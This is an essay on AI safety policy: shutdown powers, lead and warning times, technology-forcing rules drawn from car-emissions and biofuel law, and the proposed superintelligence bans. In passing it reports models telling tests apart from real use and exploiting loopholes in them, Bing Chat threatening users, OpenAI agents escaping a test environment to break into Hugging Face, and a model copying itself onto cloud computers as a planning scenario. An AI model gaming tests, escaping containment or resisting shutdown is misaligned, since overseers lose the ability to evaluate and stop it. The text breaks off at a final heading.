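# Planning AI safety policy before the technical means exist

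## What must be ready before an AI safety rule can work

AI safety policy is the set of laws, regulations and international agreements that governments use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer expert questions and operate other computer systems. Many of the rules adopted or proposed so far depend on tests, technical standards and control methods that engineers have not finished developing. Officials therefore have to plan for a period when a rule is in place but the means of complying with it, or of checking compliance, are still missing.

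A safety rule needs three things to work: a legal instrument that creates the duty or power, a body able to apply it, and a technique that lets companies comply or outsiders check them. A speed limit, for example, needs traffic law, police officers, and speedometers and radar guns. A successful laboratory demonstration shows only that a technique exists. The technique is ready when it also works reliably and can run at the scale the rule requires.

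Laws, agencies and techniques develop at different speeds. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how authorities can halt AI systems, the first text became law in December 2025, a replacement followed in March 2026, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027. That is fast for a legislature, but OpenAI alone released three new families of models in the meantime, in April, July and early September, according to its *The demand for frontier intelligence*. Reporting incidents also requires little engineering. When a law depends on technical standards, the wait is longer, and the European Union has already postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems while the supporting standards were unfinished.

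Agencies can build expertise only as fast as they get funding and hire staff. Perez describes regulators as only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate a model, which leaves them relying on the developer's account of it. Technical methods don't develop on a schedule, and they can become less effective. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review guided by over 100 experts, found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. By the time a law applies, the test that legislators wrote into it may no longer be adequate.

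Perez also tried to count which element tends to be missing, using cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Two language models from rival laboratories independently coded about 1,400 cases, and Perez kept 1,213 for analysis. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these. In 340 of those 972 cases, a means of stopping it was available but unused. In the other 632, a stop was possible but some necessary element was missing. The missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

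For the most autonomous systems, the ratio reverses, with technology missing in 30 cases and authority in 5. These numbers are small, and the 30 cases include 15 vehicles and 8 robots but only 6 software agents, which are AI systems that can act as well as answer because they have direct access to tools such as code, browsers and outside services. Perez also classed deepfakes spread through platforms as legal gaps by convention, which raises the legal share overall. The count suggests that authority has been the more common gap so far, and that technology probably becomes the more common one as systems act more on their own.

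### An order to shut down a dangerous model

Suppose officials learn that an AI agent used by thousands of companies has begun breaking into outside networks, and they want to stop it tonight.

The law has to settle in advance who may order a shutdown, which companies must obey, what evidence is enough, and how the order ends. Perez proposes that each order identify the activity to stop, give reasons, set the conditions for resuming service, and name the person who may certify that they have been met. The order would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed a fresh need for it. Affected companies should have access to prompt review. Existing law falls well short of this. Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks, and found seven with any binding stopping requirement. Three of these apply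 to systems already in operation: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean statute on information services, and Vietnam's AI law. None of the forty specifies the sequence of a shutdown or names who may authorise a return to service. A bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026 would create an American shutdown power.

The agency has to hear of the incident, judge it, reach the right people at several firms and confirm that the system has actually stopped. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, worked out what this would take for the US federal government. They recommended:

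- a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency
- auditors stationed inside AI companies, on the model of resident inspectors at nuclear plants
- a dedicated response unit
- a clear division of responsibility between departments
- regular drills

Passing a law does not by itself put most of this in place. California and New York both require developers to disclose an incident within twenty-four hours when it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but according to Perez, neither statute specifies what the recipient should do next or guarantees that the recipient has the expertise to do it. The Future Society's *ai security policy* states that "reporting is not response" and adds that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the US government's AI Action Plan also left open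 questions about implementation and authorities.

The developer needs a way to carry out the order, which is harder with agents than the term "kill switch" suggests. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different firms usually control different places. If the developer stops the model from producing output, instructions the model has already issued may still go through. If a customer cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another route. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs that investigators will want, and none of the six interventions can undo a message already sent or a payment already made.

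The developer needs a plan agreed with the other firms involved, a way to preserve records, and a way to authenticate a shutdown order, since anyone who can forge one can take the service down. The shutdown mechanism must also work if the model acts against it. This has been an active concern since July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

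Something close to a real trial took place in June 2026. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, with worldwide release on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the bypass.

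All three elements existed in some form, but they did not fit together. The legal instrument was an export control, the department had no dedicated procedure for judging whether a model was safe to run, and the available technique was much less precise than the order. Readiness depends on that fit, so checking that each element exists is not enough.

### Lead time and warning time

Lead time (*L*) is the time needed to pass a law, write its standards, staff its regulator and build the technique it requires. Warning time (*W*) is the interval between clear evidence of a danger and the harm itself. If *L* is greater than *W*, preparation can finish in time only if it begins before the evidence arrives, and a government that waits for the evidence starts too late by *L* − *W*.

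Suppose a law takes twelve months to pass, and writing standards and hiring staff then take eighteen months, done at the same time. The lead time, *L*, is thirty months. With six months' warning, work has to begin two years before the evidence is clear. Lead time is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, so it can be shortened by running steps in parallel or finishing some of them early. Once the statute, the staff and the shutdown mechanism exist, the lead time is only the time needed to issue an order and carry it out.

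Planners can roughly estimate *L* from past legislation. Nobody knows *W* until afterwards, and it depends partly on what counts as clear evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels for AI systems escaping human control. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several consistent research findings. A government that starts work at level 1 gains time but accepts more false alarms. If models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, as Bengio and colleagues report, a dangerous capability may go unnoticed until after release, which could leave very little warning or none.

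Several groups have concluded that preparing for an AI emergency takes longer than the warning time before one. A common finding across RAND's research on advanced AI, according to its *Planning and Preparedness*, is that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it begins. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises built around a robot insurgency, in which participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan to be in place beforehand.

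In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) worked more systematically, rating government capabilities against a library of crisis scenarios by whether officials could use each one within the scenario's timescale. They judged that in the vast majority of cases officials could not do so without specific preparation. The ratings were somewhat better for cyber and biological crises, because existing institutions could do part of the work. The team assigned the ratings itself, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, rated each at most twice, and treats the results as tentative. All of this evidence comes from informed people imagining emergencies, and none of it measures *L* or *W* in a real one. It is consistent with the ordinary observation that legislatures take months to act while software incidents can unfold in days.

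The inequality determines when preparation must start, but not what to prepare or whether the preparation is worthwhile if the danger never comes.

### Contingency planning

Contingency planning means deciding in advance who will do what if a particular thing happens. A contingency plan takes effect only when a trigger occurs, such as a defined event or test result, whereas the duties in ordinary regulation apply all the time. One statute often contains both. For example, a duty on developers to keep a working shutdown mechanism is ordinary regulation, and the procedure for ordering its use in an emergency is a contingency plan.

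A forecaster estimates how likely an event is and when it will happen, whereas a planner needs only to regard it as plausible, the standard Wasil and colleagues explicitly adopt. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials don't need to estimate the probability of this to ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. The answers show what is missing today. If-then commitments, which are promises that specified safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a specified capability, have a similar structure. Mengesha and colleagues describe the tests behind them as "tripwires rather than forecasts".

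A forecast can be broadly right and still lead to a poor plan. An influenza pandemic was the top risk on the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread, and the influenza preparations had not accounted for that.

Such plans also cover the periods before and after an emergency. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as areas for mass monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

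### Frontier models in late 2026

By the end of 2026 frontier models could operate a desktop computer, write and run code, and find security flaws in software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models between 9 and 18 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technology website, repeats Anthropic's scores for Claude Fable 5.2, which were 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, and, with tools allowed, 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Vendors' figures deserve some caution. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison on 206 tasks in fields from chip design to biology, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it bad at software engineering. Models' abilities remain uneven, but some are hazardous enough that Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the version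 of its newest model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to customers it has vetted.

The June suspension and the July breach drew governments' attention to the question of preparation. Company staff added to the pressure in July, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinated checkpoints for model capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Such checkpoints are useful only if somebody can measure when a model has reached them. Later that month President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits. Perez points out that the accord contains no provision for halting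 an AI system.

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma." Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Four positions recur in the debate. The first is to impose binding duties now, before the technology to meet them exists, so that companies have a reason to develop it. The second is to wait for evidence and standards, because an early mandate can create what Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls "a sort of false baseline of safety" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The third, conditional commitments, is to agree on safeguards now and bring them into force only when a model reaches a stated capability or another trigger occurs. The fourth, capacity first, is to begin with the staff, tools and response plans that a government is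 likely to need whichever rules it later adopts.

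## The case for binding duties before the technology exists

Supporters of imposing duties now rely on three premises. First, developers spend too little on safety techniques that nobody requires. Second, a legal duty leads them to spend more, as long as they expect the government to enforce it. Third, harm can happen while legislators wait, and the companies that must eventually comply become richer and better able to resist. If all three are true, legislators should set the duty before the technique exists, because the duty helps bring about the technique.

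Companies underinvest in safety because they pay for all of it but receive only part of the benefit. When a company makes its shutdown mechanism more reliable, much of the benefit goes to strangers whose networks the system might otherwise have damaged. Money spent on making the model more capable, by contrast, brings in customers. Companies still have some reason to spend on safety, since customers avoid agents that misbehave. The shortfall should therefore be worst for harms that are rare or fall mainly on outsiders.

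Companies also have reasons not to look for problems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites standard legal advice that warns firms against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer may later obtain the document. The paper also gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what went wrong, so other developers could not learn from it.

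Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, make a similar complaint about voluntary promises. A September 2026 press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and asserts that none of the three took meaningful steps to honour them. If true, this shows that voluntary promises were weak, but not how much more a legal duty would achieve, which depends on how likely the research is to succeed.

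In a simple model, a research programme costs *c* and produces the required technique with probability *s*, and the technique would be worth *b* to the company without any law. The company invests if *s* × *b* > *c*. If the law adds a penalty *F* for non-compliance, which the government imposes with probability *q*, the condition becomes *s* × (*b* + *q* × *F*) > *c*.

Suppose the programme costs $100 million, has a 50% chance of success, and would be worth $40 million to the company if it succeeded. The expected return is $20 million, so the company doesn't invest. A $1 billion penalty with a 50% chance of enforcement raises the expected return to $270 million, so the company invests. But if the research has only a 5% chance of success, the expected return with that penalty is $27 million, and even certain enforcement raises it only to $52 million. The company would then do better to spend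 its money lobbying for a delay.

Research on other complex systems supports the premise about waiting. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that by the time anyone properly understands what an AI system does in the world, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best early, when officials know least. On this view, the case for a strong measure can weaken as the evidence improves. But they also want rules that change in response to new information, which are hard to combine with a fixed target and date.

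Casper and colleagues argue from the history of industry resistance to regulation. In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies funded doubt about the risks and then cited that doubt as a reason to wait. To show how similar the arguments sound, the researchers compare a 1965 statement on tobacco and a 1990 paper on climate with a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill. The similarity is real, but it doesn't settle whether the 2024 letter was wrong, because people also make this argument when the evidence really is weak.

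### How a technology-forcing rule works

A technology-forcing rule is a legal duty that nobody can meet with existing technology and that legislators adopt in order to make companies develop what is missing. It usually has four parts:

- a performance target, which fixes the result and leaves the method to the company
- a date by which companies must meet it
- a penalty large enough to make non-compliance more expensive than research
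- a waiver, which lets the government relax the target or the date if the technology fails to arrive

The waiver is the hardest part to design. Without one, a failed research programme could force an industry to close. Everyone knows a government would be reluctant to let that happen, so the threat isn't believable. A generous waiver, such as one granted whenever no company has the technology, gives companies a reason to fail together, because each can keep operating as long as none of its rivals succeeds.

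The worry that companies will hold back safety technology is realistic. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American car manufacturers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The manufacturers settled without admitting that they had conspired. In 1970 Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, the best-known technology-forcing law.

### The Clean Air Act of 1970

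The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required 1975 model-year cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 standards allowed. 1976 model-year cars had to emit at least 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars did. No manufacturer had a production car that could meet these limits. The penalty was up to $10,000 per car, which was more than most new cars cost.

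The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend each deadline for one year only. To get a suspension, a manufacturer had to show that it had made a good-faith effort and that the technology was not available. The EPA also had to find the suspension essential to public health, welfare or the public interest, and to check that a National Academy of Sciences study had not found the technology available. If it granted the suspension, it had to set interim standards for the extra year.

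Five manufacturers applied in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused them. They challenged the refusal in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in February 1973. The dispute was mostly about durability. Cars had to meet the standards for 50,000 miles of driving, but hardly any test car had done so, and the EPA had relied on its own projections of how the equipment would age. The court held that the EPA had not shown its method to be reliable and sent the decision back.

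The judges also thought that wrongly refusing an extension would be a worse mistake than wrongly granting one. If the EPA wrongly granted an extension, the air would be somewhat dirtier for one year, with interim limits still in force. If it wrongly refused, large manufacturers might have to stop production, or the government might give in at the last moment and leave the company that had invested most in compliance at a disadvantage.

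In April 1973 the EPA granted the one-year suspension, but it set interim limits strict enough, especially in California, that carmakers began using catalytic converters. A converter passes exhaust gas over a catalyst that turns carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Most 1975 cars sold in the United States had one. Because lead ruins the catalyst, the EPA also required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974.

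Congress then postponed the final standards in 1974, the EPA suspended them again in 1975, and Congress rewrote the timetable in 1977. New cars generally met the original carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon targets in the 1981 model year, six years late. They did so with a three-way catalyst, which also reduces nitrogen oxides and needs an oxygen sensor and a computer to control the fuel mixture. By then, Congress had loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, and the EPA did not begin phasing in the original limit until 1994.

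The law missed all its deadlines but still largely achieved its purpose. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, but the industry's record in the 1960s makes it very unlikely that manufacturers would have moved as fast on their own. The interim limits probably mattered a great deal, because each postponement still left manufacturers with a stricter standard than the last one they had met.

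### The cellulosic biofuel mandate of 2007

Congress tried something similar with the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007. The Act required refiners and importers of petrol to use cellulosic biofuel, which is made from the fibrous parts of plants, such as straw, wood and grass. Nobody in the United States was producing it commercially in 2007. The requirement was to start at 100 million gallons in 2010 and rise every year to 16 billion gallons in 2022. If the EPA projected that production would fall short, it had to cut that year's requirement to the projected amount and sell refiners credits to cover their share.

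| Year | Gallons in the 2007 law | Gallons the EPA required | Qualifying fuel supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 million | about 5 million | none |
| 2011 | 250 million | about 6 million | none |
| 2012 | 500 million | 8.65 million | about 20,000 |

Refiners therefore had to buy credits for fuel that did not exist. The oil industry sued, and in January 2013, in *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA*, the same appeals court struck down the 2012 figure because the EPA had deliberately leaned towards a high projection to encourage the new industry, when the law required a neutral one. The court summarised the EPA's policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers," and pointed out that the refiners were only captive customers who could do little to get the fuel produced.

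Supply grew later, mainly because the EPA decided in 2014 that gas from landfills and similar sources could count. For 2022 the agency set the requirement at 630 million gallons, about 4% of the volume in the law, and nearly all the fuel counted toward it was gas rather than the liquid fuel Congress had wanted.

### What separated the two cases

The most obvious difference is who carried the duty. Car manufacturers designed the engines and could change them, while refiners paid for another industry's failures. AI developers are much more like the car manufacturers, since they train the models and employ many of the people who study how to make them safe. The comparison is weaker for shutting down agents, because a duty on the developer alone would not cover the tools and servers that other companies control.

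Manufacturers also had a plausible technical route. Engineers had been working on catalytic converters since the 1950s, and by 1972 the remaining problems were durability, cost and the supply of unleaded fuel. Cellulosic fuel also worked in the laboratory, but producers could not make it cheaply or in quantity. Because a working principle is not enough, legislators have to ask how much of the remaining work is ordinary engineering.

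For AI, the answer depends on the duty. Keeping tamper-proof logs, authenticating a shutdown order and isolating a test environment are difficult engineering tasks, and a deadline could plausibly speed them up. But keeping control of a system much more capable than its developers is a scientific problem. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel, introducing a bill on superintelligence in September 2026, told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how" to do it. In the model above, *s* is small and unknown for this kind of duty, and an ordinary fine does little to encourage research.

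Cars and AI also differ in how easily progress can be measured. Congress could demand a 90% cut in car emissions because officials had a standard test and a baseline in grams per mile. Legislators have no comparable unit for how controllable a model is. The biofuel mandate fell short despite being just as easy to measure, but regulators can't enforce a performance target without a way to measure it.

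Even the car emissions test eventually failed in a way that should worry AI regulators. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the official test and cut emissions only while the test was running. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but Bengio and colleagues' finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use suggests that AI developers could end up with the same problem without anyone intending it.

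Competition also helped. While American manufacturers were telling the EPA that they couldn't meet the 1975 standards, Honda demonstrated a small engine that met them without a catalyst, which made it difficult to argue that compliance was impossible. Several companies build frontier models, so one of them could similarly show that it can meet a safety standard its rivals call impossible, and it would have a commercial reason to do so if the law rewarded it. This wouldn't work if the companies agreed among themselves that the standard was impossible.

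Finally, a car had to meet the standard to be sold in the United States, wherever it was built. A government can likewise keep an unsafe model off its own market, but a model trained abroad could still break into computers at home. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Governments also find it harder to stay credible once they begin to move their deadlines, as the EU has done with its duties for high-risk AI.

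### Duties that companies can already meet

Casper and colleagues want binding duties now, but mostly of a kind that needs no new technology. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce that understanding.

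They list fifteen measures, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and documenting security, computing power and shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one. They propose letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, to make companies keep up with the best practice in the industry, but no government they examined allowed this.

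A duty to document demands less of developers than a technology-forcing rule. A developer with no means of shutting down its model can comply with the proposed shutdown rule by stating that it has none. The rule doesn't require it to build one, although the embarrassment of publishing the admission might push it to do so, and a court might later hold the admission against it. In return for demanding less, the government gets information immediately and runs little risk of ordering something impossible.

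Casper and colleagues answer two objections to documentation requirements. The first is that they are costly. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is much cheaper than a substantive restriction, and that leading developers have already promised to do the more expensive items, such as risk assessments. The second objection is that documentation leads to heavier regulation. They reply that it would do so only if the information persuaded policymakers to go further, and they argue that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

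The case for process rules is convincing, but it assumes that the information they produce is useful. Evidence from unreliable tests could give officials false confidence, and a small agency might not be able to interpret what it receives. Still, process rules could supply the measurements that technology-forcing rules for AI lack. Federal emission limits for cars, with an official test procedure, had been in force since the 1968 model year, and Congress drew on them when it chose its 90% target. AI policy could likewise start with measurement and set performance targets afterwards.

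### Two bills to ban superintelligence

Two bills introduced in September 2026 go much further than requiring documentation. Both would prohibit artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields.

Sobel's UK bill instead defines superintelligence by the threat it poses. The campaign group ControlAI's draft text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written before Sobel introduced the bill, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing one intentionally or recklessly would be a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

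The draft also restricts steps that might lead there. It would ban projects to let AI systems do AI research with substantial autonomy. The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions to stop models from becoming materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. The precautions include filtering the training data and managing other abilities that might improve the restricted ones.

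Those precautions are the most technology-forcing part of the draft. A model that gets better at finding bugs also tends to get better at exploiting them, and developers have no dependable way to improve one ability without improving the other. The draft partly allows for this difficulty by requiring the home secretary, before prescribing any precautions, to explain to Parliament how each is supposed to work and why together they give reasonable assurance. The home secretary must then review that explanation at least every six months. The Act would come into force three months after becoming law, which leaves little time for the research.

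*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill from Sanders and Casar, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. It would prohibit systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown commands, from other models. This requirement also depends on a technique that developers have not mastered. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

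The pause would apply to advanced systems, which the bill defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The head of the new department would adjust this threshold each year. Outside estimates put GPT-4, a 2023 model, above it, so the pause would cover practically all of today's frontier models. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems or deploy unreleased ones. Read literally, that would also stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a safety fault. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set its rules, and that companies would then need a charter from it to build or sell advanced AI.

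The American ban on superintelligence is permanent, and the pause depends on hiring staff and writing rules, which a government could do without any progress in safety research. The British draft has no expiry clause, and it requires courts deciding whether a developer was reckless to disregard precautions designed to manage a superintelligent system rather than prevent one. Supporters often describe a ban of this kind differently, as lasting until developers can show that superintelligence is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition that would end only after broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

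A ban that ended when developers proved their systems safe would be an extremely strong technology-forcing rule, because success would open the whole market to them. In the model above, *F* might be hundreds of billions of dollars, so research with even a 5% chance of success would be well worth paying for. Under a permanent ban like the one in these bills, successful research earns the company nothing. The bills may achieve their stated aim of preventing superintelligence, but they give developers little reason to learn how to control it.

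Neither bill is likely to pass soon. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the UK government will not support Sobel's bill, although it is exploring narrower measures on national security. Both American versions remain in committee, and the administration has ruled out compulsory licensing of new models. Sanders plans to revive his version when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Some AI safety campaigners have also held back. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

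### Is an unmeetable duty a ban in disguise?

The main objection to technology-forcing rules for AI is that a duty nobody can meet has the same effect as a prohibition. If a law allows only models that pass a safety test, and no model can pass it, it bans every model. Legislators would then have stopped a technology without debating whether to stop it, and the companies best placed to do the safety research needed to pass the test might leave the country or close their AI programmes.

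Supporters have a good historical argument for imposing ordinary safety duties before the technology exists. Companies often say that a standard is impossible when it is merely expensive, and officials can't easily tell which is true. In 1970 Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the Clean Air bill could stop car production. Manufacturers kept producing cars, with the help of extensions and interim limits. A well-designed waiver lets the government find out whether a target is really out of reach without shutting down the industry.

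The biofuel mandate shows the limits of that reply. The companies were right that the fuel did not exist, and the waiver helped them only by dropping most of the target. A technology-forcing rule can therefore fail if the government misjudges how close the technology is.

For superintelligence, supporters accept that the rule is a ban and call it one in the title of the American bill. They think a company that wants to build something it may be unable to control should have to show that it can control it, and that the public is entitled to refuse until it does. A former UK defence secretary, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, compares the scale of the threat to nuclear war and argues that Britain should ban superintelligence first and then seek other countries' support for the ban.

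The strength of this argument depends on which mistake would do more harm. The judges in 1973 made that comparison and favoured an extension because an unnecessary year of dirtier air was a smaller loss than an unnecessary shutdown of the car industry. If mistakenly permitting an AI system could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, permission is the worse mistake, and a duty that is impossible to meet, which is in effect a ban, may be justified. If the catastrophe is very unlikely, or if other countries would build the system anyway, the ban gives up large benefits in medicine and science for little extra safety.

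The argument for a ban is much stronger for systems that might escape human control than for the models companies sell today. The American pause covers both, so its supporters need a separate argument for stopping current models while a department hires its staff. Lifting a ban would also require an agreed way to show that a system is safe. No such test exists, and legislators who wrote one into law now would be guessing at what it should measure.

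## The case for waiting until evidence and standards exist

Legislators who write a rule before the tests exist have to guess what to require, and people who want governments to wait are concerned about the harm a wrong guess would do. Though many of them accept that companies spend too little on safety, they oppose early substantive duties. They say such duties require the wrong thing, favour large companies, set a minimum that companies won't exceed, and stay in force long after the mistake is obvious.

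### What an early rule can get wrong

Even the definition of a frontier model can go out of date. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a US House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come after the initial training, partly from letting models use more computing power when answering. The House bill counts later rounds of training towards the threshold but not the computing power used when answering, so a model could become dangerous while staying below the threshold. The bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a model.

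In a disclosure law, this mistake means officials miss some reports. If the same threshold decided who needed a licence, it could let a dangerous model through and hold up a harmless one.

New York has already had to correct an early AI law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and the replacement became law about three months later.

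The worry that rules favor large companies comes from fixed costs. Suppose lawyers, auditors and testers cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% for one with $100 million. Legislators can exempt smaller companies, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its heavier duties for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A supporter of the bill quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office says this leaves start-ups free to build. The objection is therefore fairly weak against rules for frontier models, which very few companies can afford to train, but stronger against rules for AI products in general.

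Car safety provides an example of companies stopping at the minimum. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, began testing crashes at the driver's front corner, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. This was a consumer rating, but a legal test could have the same effect, which is the "false baseline" that Thierer fears. The test still made drivers safer, and the institute later added a passenger-side rating.

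The claim that early rules are hard to repeal has mixed support. The EPA cut the cellulosic biofuel requirement every year from 2010 to 2022, yet Congress never repealed the schedule. Companies that have paid to comply may defend a rule because it burdens newcomers, and a politician who votes for repeal risks blame for the next accident. New York, however, fixed its law quickly, before any duty applied or any company had organised itself around the first version.

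### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One of his examples was an Edwardian royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

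*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why knowledge of a technology's effects comes late. Early designs are still changing, and many effects appear only after people have built products, used them at scale and reorganised their work around them. That reorganisation also makes the technology hard to change.

The dilemma doesn't by itself favour waiting, since a government that waits gains knowledge but loses control. Collingridge advised making decisions that people could correct later. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite his dilemma much more often than they engage with his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, preferring systems that tolerate mistakes, and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched. For example, a hospital that can switch between AI suppliers can stop using a faulty model much more easily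 than one that has built all its records around that model.

His advice about technologies also applies to the rules that govern them. An early rule is less risky if officials can revise it easily. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would annually review the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, a modest step in that direction.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, which closely resembles Collingridge's. It arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. By early 2026, they report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Collingridge could assume that time would bring knowledge, but this is less certain with AI because safety tests have become less reliable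 and companies replace their models so often that a careful year-long study may describe a model hardly anyone still uses.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and both those who favor acting now and those who favor waiting can cite the dilemma. A government deciding between them has to compare the mistake of acting too early with the mistake of waiting too long.

### An illustrative calculation

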